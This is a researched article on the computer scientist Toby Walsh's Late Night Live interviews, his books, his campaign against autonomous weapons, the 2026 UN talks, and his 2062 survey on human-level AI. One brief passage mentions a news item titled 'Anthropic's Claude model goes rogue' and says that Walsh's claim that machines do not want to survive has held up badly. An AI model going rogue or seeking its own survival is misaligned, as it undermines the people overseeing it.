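# Toby Walsh's interviews with Phillip Adams on Late Night Live

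## The interviews and what is on record about them

Toby Walsh is a computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at UNSW Sydney. According to his own record, he was a guest three times between 2017 and 2023 on *Late Night Live*, an evening interview programme on ABC Radio National, the talk network of Australia's public broadcaster. Phillip Adams presented the programme from 1991 to 2024. In his books and talks from those years, Walsh returned repeatedly to three subjects: weapons that select and attack targets without a further human decision, when machines might match people at all mental tasks, and the ethics of AI systems already in use.

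### Walsh, Adams and the programme

Walsh, who is British, studied theoretical physics and mathematics at Cambridge and took his doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. His technical research, most of which has little to do with killer robots, includes constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet (such as no teacher being in two classrooms at once) and the computer searches for one. He has also worked on satisfiability, the problem of whether any assignment of "true" and "false" makes a logical formula true, and on computational social choice, which studies procedures such as voting that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Recently he has applied this kind of work to matching donated organs with patients.

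Walsh's page on the university's website, *Toby Walsh*, lists him as chief scientist of UNSW.ai, the university's AI institute, and as Laureate Fellow and Scientia Professor in its computing school. He has chaired the learned academies' expert group that advised the Australian government on AI. He has also campaigned at the United Nations for a ban on autonomous weapons, and he says this advocacy got him "banned indefinitely" from Russia. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes a parliamentary hearing on 21 October 2026 at which Senator Jonathon Duniam, the committee's deputy chair, criticised Walsh over a newspaper article. Walsh had written that the committee should have put harder questions to Jason Kwon of OpenAI, and Duniam asked why Walsh had not supplied them.

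Adams, born in 1939, left school without finishing and went into advertising, where his agency's campaigns included the sun-safety slogan "Slip, Slop, Slap". He then helped to revive the Australian film industry in the 1970s. He came to radio late, and the trade site radioinfo wrote when he retired that he had been an established voice in both industries before he first turned on a microphone. He announced his departure in February 2024. Manning (2024), in *Phillip Adams announces RN show to end in June*, reported that he told listeners he had always planned to die at the microphone but that this "would be a bit unfair to the cleaners". His last programme went out on 27 June 2024, and the journalist David Marr took over on 15 July. Baumann (2024) had given both dates in advance in *David Marr to host RN Late Night Live, replacing Phillip Adams*.

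*Late Night Live* runs for an hour from just after ten at night, Monday to Thursday, with a repeat the following afternoon. Most editions have three segments, though a single guest sometimes gets the full hour. The producers choose the topics and guests and suggest questions, which the presenter can use or ignore. Adams's manner was relaxed and not adversarial, and writers liked it. When he left, the Australian Society of Authors gathered tributes, including one from Helen Garner, who praised his "warm, swervy interviewing manner". A scientist with a book for general readers was a natural guest for such a programme, so Walsh's books may help explain why he appeared.

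### Three dates

Walsh's web page has a long, dated list of his broadcasts, talks and events, including thirteen interviews for 15 July 2026 alone. The list begins in March 2017 and, as of 5 August 2026, had three entries for *Late Night Live*.

| Date | Wording of the entry | Most recent book | Time since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 27 September 2017 | "Late Night Live, ABC RN. Interview." | *It's Alive!* | Six and a half weeks after a festival talk under that title |
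| Wednesday 17 April 2019 | "ABC RN, Late Night Live. Interview with Philip Adams." | *2062* | Eight months after the launch |
| Monday 15 May 2023 | "ABC RN. Late Night Live. Interview." | *Machines Behaving Badly* | A year after the launch |

Only the 2019 entry names the presenter, and it misspells his first name as "Philip". Adams probably conducted the other two interviews as well, since he was the regular host throughout, but the programme sometimes used stand-in presenters.

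None of the three entries gives a subject, so the last two columns of the table are inferred from dates, more loosely for some years than for others.

The 2017 pairing is the closest. Walsh gave a talk called "It's Alive" at the Bendigo Writers Festival on 12 August and sat on a panel there the next day. He then spent a week in Melbourne hosting public events on AI before the radio interview in late September. This schedule is consistent with an author promoting a first popular book.

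When Walsh spoke to Adams in April 2019, *2062* had been launched eight months earlier, but he was still talking about it at festivals, including the Sydney Writers' Festival two weeks later. He may also have been giving interviews about his earlier book, *It's Alive!*, which he discusses in the Better Reading podcast *The Future of Artificial Intelligence with Toby Walsh*. The podcast's page has no date, but Walsh's list has a single Better Reading entry, for 27 March 2019. If that is the same episode, he gave the interview three weeks before he spoke to Adams. In the first half of April he also lectured on killer robots in Aachen and gave a radio interview titled "Is it too late to make ethical AI?". The segment with Adams could have been about any of these subjects.

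The third pairing, of the May 2023 interview with *Machines Behaving Badly*, is the weakest. The book had been out for a year by then, and the list has no *Late Night Live* entry for 2022, when it was new. Other Radio National programmes had Walsh on that year, *Big Ideas* on 1 June and *Conversations* on 6 June, both within five weeks of the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Walsh's diary for the first half of 2023 lists many interviews about it. Two days before the broadcast, he took part in a Brisbane Writers Festival session called "Faking It", the title of the book he would publish that October. His essay on deception in AI was also due in the magazine *Griffith Review* early in May. Judging by the dates alone, ChatGPT and the new essay are more likely to have prompted the interview than a book from the previous year, although the ethical questions overlap.

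### The three books

*It's Alive!: Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots* (2017) appeared in Britain as *Android Dreams* and in the United States as *Machines That Think*. A conversation with Walsh billed as "Android Dreams", such as one in Melbourne in August 2017, is therefore about this book. The World Science Festival's speaker profile, *Toby Walsh*, describes it as a book on the history and present of AI. The logic piano of the subtitle was a keyboard machine that the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons built in the 1860s to draw conclusions from premises.

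*2062: The World that AI Made* (2018) takes its name from a survey in which Walsh asked experts when machines would match people. It kept its title in English overseas. The book is mostly about the consequences of AI. According to *2062*, a summary of Walsh's interview on the Irish programme Bridging the Gaps, it covers AI's effect on work, war, politics, economics, and everyday life and death, as well as whether robots will become conscious and whether people will upload their brains to the cloud. Walsh calls the people living in that future *homo digitalis*. The summary emphasises choices to be made now, so the date in the book's title is more a deadline for those choices than a prediction.

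*Machines Behaving Badly: The Morality of AI* (2022), which has the same title in Britain, turns from the future to the moral problems AI already causes. Walsh bases his arguments on systems that went wrong in use. He examines the machines, the people and companies that build them, and what it means to let a machine act on its own.

### How far the list can be trusted

A list like this is decent evidence that an interview took place. Walsh had no obvious reason to invent a radio appearance among so many others, and anyone with access to the programme's archive could discover a false entry. All three dates also fall between Monday and Thursday, when *Late Night Live* is on air, but this is a weak check because three dates picked at random would pass it nearly one time in five.

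The list is much weaker evidence of what Walsh did not do. It starts on 18 March 2017, so it would not show an earlier appearance with Adams, and Walsh was in the news well before then, notably in 2015, when he helped to release an open letter against autonomous weapons. It also has no entries between 25 June and 8 August 2017. Walsh types up the list himself, and it contains mistakes. Misspellings are common, some entries are out of order, and an interview with a Dubai station, dated 10 October 2025, appears a second time among the entries for mid-December that year. An event in August 2023 has "2024" in its name. A date could therefore be off by a day or more, and a fourth or fifth interview could be missing.

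The same caution applies to the years after 2023. The list has no entries for *Late Night Live* from Adams's last six months, or from the start of Marr's tenure to early August 2026. Walsh has since published another book, *God AI*. The Illawarra Grammar School's *TIGS Talk* (2026), an invitation to one of his evening lectures, gave its release date as 1 September 2026. The Weekly Times' *Author's platform* (2026) announced that he would present it at Ryde Library in Sydney at the end of October. An interview about that book would be too recent to appear on the August list.

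An entry that reads "Interview" doesn't record what Adams asked, what Walsh answered, how long they talked or whether they agreed. This account doesn't draw on the recordings. The views attributed to Walsh here come from his books, papers and other interviews, so they show what he was saying around the time of each broadcast, not necessarily what he said to Adams.

Searching the programme's archive for the episodes by date is likely to work better than searching by title, since an edition with three segments may take its headline from another guest. The repeat goes out the next day, so that date is also worth trying. In January the programme replays selected segments from the previous year, so a January episode with Walsh may be a repeat of one of these three interviews.

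### What Walsh was saying at the time

In autumn 2017, close to the date of the first *Late Night Live* interview, Walsh also had two broadcast conversations, one on BBC Radio 4 on 4 October (he lists the programme as "Thinking Aloud") and one in London for the *Wired UK* podcast on 13 October. The events he hosted in Melbourne that August reflect the range of his interests, with titles including "Is the Singularity near?", "Killer Robots, the End of War?" and "The End of Work?". The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that their intelligence far exceeds ours. On 24 October, four weeks after *Late Night Live*, Walsh spoke in a public debate in Sydney against the proposition that humanity is designing its own demise.

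The interview most closely related to the 2019 one is Walsh's *Bridging the Gaps* conversation about *2062*, which he lists under 11 April, six days before he spoke to Adams.

Griffith University's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence* is by far the fullest record of Walsh's views from around the time of any of these interviews. It is a transcript of his interview with the journalist Kerry O'Brien before an audience on the Gold Coast on 27 April 2023, eighteen days before his third *Late Night Live* interview. Much of it concerns deception. Walsh told O'Brien that deceit had been part of artificial intelligence from the start, because the mathematician Alan Turing's test for a thinking machine was whether it could pass for a person in conversation. He said machines could now do that, and he was worried about results such as cloned voices that phone relatives to ask for money, or an artificial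 Donald Trump that could phone every American voter and hold a separate conversation with each. He did not think chatbots understood what they produced. They were "saying what's probable, not what's true", so he refused to call their errors lies, since a liar has to know the truth.

Walsh was more hopeful about regulation than his interviewer, O'Brien, who doubted that governments could keep up with technology companies. Walsh accepted that a worldwide agreement was out of reach for now, but thought that national laws spread by imitation. His example was the European Union's data protection law, which he said seventeen countries outside Europe had more or less copied. He added that fines set as a share of a company's worldwide turnover tended to get its attention. Asked at the end how he balanced optimism and pessimism, he said he was optimistic about the long term but expected "an incredibly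 bumpy road" on the way.

Walsh's interview with O'Brien shows what he thought that spring, when ChatGPT was new, and how he connected his subjects, but it is a poor guide to the broadcast because O'Brien's questions were not Adams's. Walsh told O'Brien that intelligence in itself did not trouble him much. He saw autonomy, the freedom of a machine to act with little or no human oversight, as ethically new because nobody can punish a machine for what it does. He was content to see that freedom given to cars, which he expected to save lives. He wanted it kept from weapons, and had just made a submission to a House of Lords committee on the subject.

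## Autonomous weapons: the case for a ban and what has happened since

Walsh took up the cause around 2013, after reading about military robots and noticing how few of his AI colleagues had thought about them. In a 2019 *New York Times* interview with Claudia Dreifus, reprinted in the NZ Herald, he said that those who had considered the subject believed killer robots were far in the future. Walsh thought they were close. People on the ground were already controlling armed drones over Afghanistan, and he considered it "a small technical step" to make them autonomous.

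All three books discuss autonomous weapons. *2062* has a chapter called "The End of War", and *Machines Behaving Badly* covers the weapons in its discussion of autonomy, alongside self-driving cars.

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Read literally, that definition covers some old weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980 and which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it by itself. Campaigners mostly worry about weapons that search for and attack people, not defensive guns like the Phalanx.

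### Walsh's arguments

Walsh's moral argument is that deciding to kill someone takes moral judgement, which depends on compassion and a sense of right and wrong, and that machines have neither. So, as he told Dreifus, "you can't have machines deciding whether humans live or die". If the premises are right, the argument holds however accurate the machines become.

People who judge weapons by their results will not accept this. A frightened soldier has compassion but may still shoot the wrong family, whereas a robot does not panic or want revenge, and its makers could perhaps program it to obey the laws of war. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (December 2025) recognised that new technologies could in some circumstances help to protect civilians. Walsh had answered this argument in 2019 by saying that nobody knew how to program something as subtle as humanitarian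 law. An attacker has to tell soldiers from civilians, notice when a man is trying to surrender, and weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military gain. This reply is weaker than the moral argument because better technology could overturn it. AI systems can now discuss such legal questions fluently, although a cheap drone with a camera and a small chip is far from being able to apply the answers.

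Walsh also fears that the weapons could be used to kill particular groups of people. He told Dreifus that someone could add facial recognition and give the order "Only kill children". This is compatible with his complaint that machines can't tell whom they may lawfully attack, because sorting faces by apparent age or ethnicity is a different task that only requires pattern matching. A person planning a massacre can also tolerate mistakes that would make a military attack unlawful.

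Walsh's point that nobody can punish a machine raises a problem of accountability in war, because the laws of war depend on being able to punish someone. With an autonomous weapon, the commander did not pick the target, and the programmer may never have imagined the situation. Walsh adds that victims may not know which country or group attacked them. His example was a 2018 drone attack on a Russian-Syrian base, but any unmanned aircraft raises the same problem, even when a person chooses the target.

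Opponents of a treaty answer that existing law is enough. In its 2025 resolution, the General Assembly affirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with it. Opponents argue that a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is therefore already answerable for the deaths. This argument deals with recklessness, but it handles less well the case of a weapon that passed its tests and then killed a wedding party for reasons nobody foresaw. Campaigners want to close this gap with a rule of "meaningful human control", under which a person must make, and answer for, the decision to use force. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and states have argued ever since about what "meaningful" requires.

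The argument about scale is that armies need people willing to fight and ordinary drones need pilots, but a handful of people with enough money could send out thousands of drones that find their own targets. The number of dead would then no longer depend on the number of attackers. Walsh therefore calls autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction. He told Dreifus that the world had banned all other weapons of mass destruction, which is an overstatement. Treaties outlaw biological and chemical weapons almost everywhere, but the treaty banning nuclear weapons had only 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

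Walsh expects the weapons to spread because they need no rare materials and people can make some of them with a 3D printer. Terrorists could buy or build them. Despots would also want them because a machine will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If one major power builds such weapons, its rivals will feel they must do the same, and an arms race will follow. This pressure is a reason for a treaty, but it also explains why the countries best able to build the weapons are the least willing to give them up.

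None of this requires an intelligent machine. Walsh dislikes *The Terminator*, whose technology he called "far, far away", and worries about mundane drones that make mistakes. He told Dreifus that machines have no wish to survive or to rule anyone, and will do exactly what people tell them to do, however perverse. That still seems right about simple drones, but it has held up badly as a general claim about AI. On 30 July 2026 the ABC interviewed him for an item he lists as "Anthropic's Claude model goes rogue".

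### The letters and the campaign

In 2015 Walsh organised a debate on autonomous weapons at a scientific conference. Soon afterwards Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked him to help circulate an open letter. They released it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. According to Walsh, the letter had more than 5,000 signatures by the end of the conference.

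The letter's signatories asked for a narrower ban than the headlines suggested. It would cover "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and they expressly excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets people choose. They expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades" and to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for any significant military power to mass-produce and certain to reach the black market.

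A letter from company founders followed on 21 August 2017, when the same conference series met in Melbourne. Its 116 signatories came from 26 countries and included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, another founder of DeepMind. They asked the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", though newspapers reported it as a call for one. The founders also complained that the first meeting of the CCW's expert group, due to start that day, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues.

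In early November 2017, 122 Australian AI researchers wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, asking that Australia become the twentieth country to support a ban on autonomous weapons. Canadian colleagues sent a similar letter to Justin Trudeau. Turnbull's government did not take up the request. Walsh spoke at the UN in Geneva on 13 November, the day the delayed expert group began meeting.

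He had his most direct success the next spring, when he organised a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than fifty researchers abroad joined it. A university that depends on foreign colleagues is easier to embarrass than a defence ministry, and within days KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh then called off the boycott.

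By the time Walsh spoke to Dreifus, he had briefed a UN under-secretary-general and counted 28 countries in favour of a ban. He named the United States, Britain, Russia, Israel and South Korea as opponents. China wanted to ban the use of the weapons but not their development. Walsh has continued this work since, and his more recent events include a September 2025 panel on regulating military AI.

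The letters are good evidence of what people in the field thought would soon be technically possible, but AI researchers have no special knowledge of whether a treaty would work.

### Could a ban hold?

Walsh's own premises imply that a ban would be hard to verify. If turning a piloted drone into an autonomous one is a small technical step, an inspector can't tell which kind it is by looking at it, and the owner can install new software after the inspection.

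Walsh's answer is the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 the states in the CCW agreed to a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was using them in war. Walsh told Dreifus that two arms companies, one Chinese and one American, had just announced that they would sell such lasers, and that neither went ahead. The protocol has no inspectors, but it seems to work because companies do not want to advertise an illegal product and armies do not want to be caught with one.

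But governments gave up very little when they banned blinding lasers in 1995, because an army that can already shoot enemy soldiers gains little from being able to blind them. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio is very useful to an army at war. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon early and without inspections, but it is poor evidence that they will ban one they badly want.

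Chemical weapons are a harder test, since armies had used them on a huge scale. The 1993 convention has a permanent inspectorate, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The ban ended open production and trade, but Syria's government went on using gas after it joined in 2013. Inspectors could also look for factories, precursor chemicals and residues in soil and blood, whereas software leaves less evidence to find.

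At most, these comparisons support the claim that a ban would discourage arms companies from selling autonomous weapons openly and governments from boasting about them. It would do least to stop terrorists with 3D printers, who feature heavily in Walsh's argument.

Walsh also argued in 2019 that the time to ban a weapon is before it is available, but that time may have passed. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Arab News, 2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force without human intervention. Activists were more cautious in November, saying in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, the American network, 2026) that such drones had been used in some select instances but not widely rolled out.

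### What has happened in war

The best-known case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting the year before, in which forces of the Tripoli government had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it listed included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, which it classed as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel described what the drone could do, but did not identify any strike in which the drone had chosen the target, or anyone killed that way. Many newspapers nevertheless took the report to mean that a robot had hunted down and killed people on its own for the first time. The drone's presence is well supported, but its autonomous use remains an allegation. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to give the order to attack.

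In Ukraine, jamming is pushing drone makers towards autonomy. A drone that loses its radio link usually misses, so engineers on both sides have added software that keeps tracking a target over the last few hundred metres, after the pilot has selected it on a screen. Such a drone is close to an autonomous weapon but does not meet the definition used here. One Ukrainian manufacturer told *New Scientist* in October 2023 that its Saker Scout drones had gone further, finding and attacking Russian vehicles on their own, on a small scale. This may be true, but the manufacturer is not an independent source because it sells the drones.

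Gaza differs because the disputed systems there are not weapons. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines *+972* and *Local Call* published six intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a program that rated people by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. Some officers spent about twenty seconds on each name, often checking little more than that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. In both accounts, people approved the targets and carried out the strikes.

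A treaty confined to weapons that choose their own targets would therefore not cover Lavender. Yet if the officers' account is right, a person approved each target with hardly any thought, and a rule requiring meaningful human control would have to forbid that kind of approval. Campaigners sometimes treat the two technologies as one. After the November 2026 talks, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads the coalition Stop Killer Robots, spoke of autonomous weapons technology "including AI in the targeting cycle", which could cover both an attack drone and a list of names.

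The evidence of autonomous attacks in the 2026 conflict with Iran is thinner still. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Iran among the wars in which armies are deploying "autonomous weapons — particularly drones", but it counts drones in general and identifies no attack there in which a machine chose the target. Walsh gave at least four interviews on the subject that March. He recorded a podcast with Josh Szeps called "AI, Iran and Automated War" on 2 March, then spoke about AI and war on Network 10 on 14 March, on Nine's *60 Minutes* on 15 March, and on a panel for the Turkish broadcaster TRT on 19 March. The titles do not show whether he was discussing weapons that choose targets or software that advises people.

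Walsh's warning about cheap weapons has held up better than his warning about autonomous ones. Deen quotes the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, attributing most of a year's casualties in Ukraine to drones, and cites a Sudanese official's claim that a single drone attack killed more than 150 people. Cheap drones have spread quickly and killed many civilians, as Walsh feared, but people have mostly still chosen the targets. These wars have not tested whether a few people could kill thousands by sending out machines without pilots.

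### The talks at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, since 2023. Assembly resolutions are not binding, but they show how opinion is moving. The votes below are from the full Assembly.

| Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
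| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The majorities are large partly because the resolutions call for little. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) explained that the 2024 text only set up informal consultations because a few states, notably the United States, fought against a mandate for treaty talks. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. In 2025 the United States, Israel and Burundi voted against, while China abstained again. The 2025 resolution, which fell well short of a ban, called on the states in the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

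In the latest vote, in October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That was seven more than in the committee's November 2025 vote, when 156 states voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

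The states in the CCW decide by consensus in Geneva, so any one of them can block an agreement. Pressure on them rose through 2026. In August, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported a new appeal in which Mirjana Spoljaric of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a legally binding instrument. On 5 September, 128 countries, the same number as have ratified the convention, agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Campaigners were unimpressed, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) called the expert group's report heavily watered down. Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the next meeting is the most detailed.

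That meeting was the convention's review conference, from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of such rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But Russia had blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and delegates worked informally all week.

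Løvold describes how the proposal grew weaker. By Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". They had also proposed wording under which the new rules would mainly clarify or codify existing law, which reflected the old argument that existing law is enough. On Friday the proposed protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone.

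The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, ABC News reported, though she admitted it could be seen less favourably. Her description is generous, because Russia and the United States kept their veto over whatever comes next.

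Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as governments did in the Oslo process that led to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this if the 2027 and 2028 talks fail. Their treaty would have clearer rules, but the countries that lead in building the weapons would probably not join. Governments also negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the CCW, and by December 2025 several of its members were reportedly planning to withdraw.

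## Human-level AI by 2062: the survey behind the date

Walsh's case against autonomous weapons applies to stupid machines as well as clever ones, but his book *2062* starts from machines as intelligent as people. The book's title comes from a survey he ran in early 2017, which was mainly about jobs.

### The survey

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at risk of automation within two decades. They used a program trained on 70 occupations. A small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had labelled these occupations by hand, marking 37 as at risk. Walsh wanted many more people to check those labels, and he reported the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017).

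Three groups answered the survey between 20 January and 5 February 2017. The first was 200 researchers who had published papers at two selective AI conferences, AAAI in 2015 and IJCAI in 2011. The second was 101 roboticists, who had either published at a leading robotics conference or were Fellows of the main professional society. Walsh kept sending them questionnaires until he had at least 100 replies. The third was 548 readers of *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, who followed a link in an article about a poker program beating top players. Walsh called these readers non-experts, but they were not representative of the public, since 85% had a degree.

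After sorting the 70 occupations, respondents reached the question about human-level AI, which Walsh called "high-level machine intelligence". He defined it as a computer that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents estimated when the chance of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, choosing from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never. Walsh took the definition from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 so that he could compare the results.

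| Group | Replies | Median date for 10% | Median date for 50% | Median date for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 200 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Roboticists | 101 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Readers of *The Conversation* | 548 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The experts also thought fewer jobs were at risk of automation. On average, the AI researchers rated 31 of the 70 occupations as at risk and the roboticists 29, compared with 36.5 for the readers. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare for automation than the public feared, and that researchers should try to dampen public expectations.

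Respondents could not choose "2061", because the survey offered no date between 2050 and 2075. Walsh estimated the median by interpolating between the share of people who had chosen a date up to 2050 and the share who had chosen one up to 2075, to find the year when the total would pass one half. The single-year precision is therefore an artefact of the method. The two expert medians for 90% are less reliable, since they fall after 2100, the last dated option, and Walsh doesn't explain how he placed them.

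The year 2062 doesn't appear in the paper, but the median for the two expert groups combined must lie between 2061 and 2065. Averaging those two dates, weighted by group size, gives 2062.3, which is probably where the title comes from.

### What a median of 2062 means

Suppose five researchers each name the year by which they think human-level AI is as likely as not, and their answers are 2035, 2048, 2062, 2090 and never. The median is 2062, because two answers are earlier and two are later. Even the researcher who answered 2062 thinks there is a 50% chance that human-level AI won't exist by then. If the five put the chance of having it by 2062 at 90%, 65%, 50%, 30% and 5%, their average would be 48%.

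The median also hides how much they disagree. If the fourth researcher changed 2090 to 2300, it would still be 2062.

The publicity for the book was much more definite, calling 2062 the year "by which we will have built machines as intelligent as us". The survey had put the odds at even, and had asked about most professions rather than intelligence in general. The blurb for Walsh's talk at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in 2018 did credit the date to experts. UNSW (2018), reporting on the same talk, wrote that Walsh himself "considers 2062 the year that artificial intelligence will match human intelligence". The news agency IANS copied that sentence, and Business Standard's *AI will match human intelligence by 2062* presented the date to Indian readers as one expert's prediction.

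In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Walsh had predicted that AI with more than human intelligence was "just 30 or 40 years away", which would be between 2046 and 2056, earlier than 2062. He may have moved towards his colleagues' view after seeing the survey, or the university may have attributed their date to him.

Much of what he said at the festival didn't depend on the date. He said he was getting nervous "even without machines that are very smart". One of his examples was the smartwatch, whose terms of service can mean that the wearer doesn't own the data it collects. He said people can lie about what they like but can't fake their heartbeat, so an advertiser with that data could tell how they really respond. He also rejected the idea that technology develops by itself and society has to put up with the result. In an interview about the book for the Goethe-Institut's *A golden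 age of philosophy*, he argued that people should treat machines as allies and co-creators, and less as competitors.

### What surveys of experts can show

A survey like this is a reasonable way to find out what a profession believes, but it is less useful for predicting what will happen. The results also depend on who replies and how the question is worded.

Walsh had suspected that Müller and Bostrom's survey gave dates that were too early because of who had answered it. Their largest group was 72 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers in this small field are trying to build human-level AI and might be expected to think it is close. The survey was completed by 64% of the conference delegates, compared with 31% of everyone approached, and the delegates gave earlier dates than the other respondents. Walsh's experts, most of whom worked on narrower problems,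 gave a date about two decades later for even odds of human-level AI. The comparison supports his suspicion, but it doesn't show which group was right. His own sample has a similar weakness, since he gives no response rate for either group of experts.

Small changes in wording also matter. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI institute in Seattle, asked Fellows of the field's American association when they expected superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% said it was more than 25 years away and 25% said never. Those answers look far more sceptical than the ones Müller and Bostrom received, but Etzioni asked about a much more capable machine.

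Katja Grace and colleagues have run the larger surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) they wrote to 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter test than Walsh's. The answer was still 2061. A separate question about when machines could fully automate every occupation produced a date of about 2138. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Walsh's respondents had just answered seven questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their dates later too.

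In 2022 the answer to Grace's question about tasks was almost unchanged, at 2060. Her team asked again in autumn 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and 2,778 people replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the date had fallen to 2047. These dates aren't strictly medians like Walsh's. The team fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Still, it is striking that researchers moved their forecast forward by thirteen years in little more than a year, once they had seen ChatGPT.

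AI researchers have a poor record of predicting dates. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that collects failed forecasts, records Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. These predictions were much too early, which gave later researchers good reason to be cautious, but the experts of 2017 now seem to have made the opposite mistake and predicted dates that were too late.

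### Why Walsh doubted a singularity

Many people who expect human-level AI also expect it to far surpass humans soon afterwards. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Walsh gave six arguments that such a singularity, with intelligence growing exponentially, was improbable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had made similar arguments but was inclined to think a singularity probable, and he answered each of Walsh's arguments in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017).

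Walsh first argued that although computers are faster than brains, a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has done the experiment, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn. His comparison with computer chips is more persuasive. An old Intel 286 is too slow to recognise live speech, but could do it if it were sped up. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that an AGI might think up to a million times faster than a person. Speed on that scale would help a great deal, but only if the machine could already do research.

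Walsh also saw no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point. Copernicus and Darwin had shown that people are less special than they thought, and he expected AI to do the same. Yampolskiy appealed to a result in the theory of computation that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute whatever any computer can. But the same is true of very simple computers, and they haven't undergone runaway self-improvement. A better reply is that the threshold may only require a machine that is good at AI research, whatever its general intelligence.

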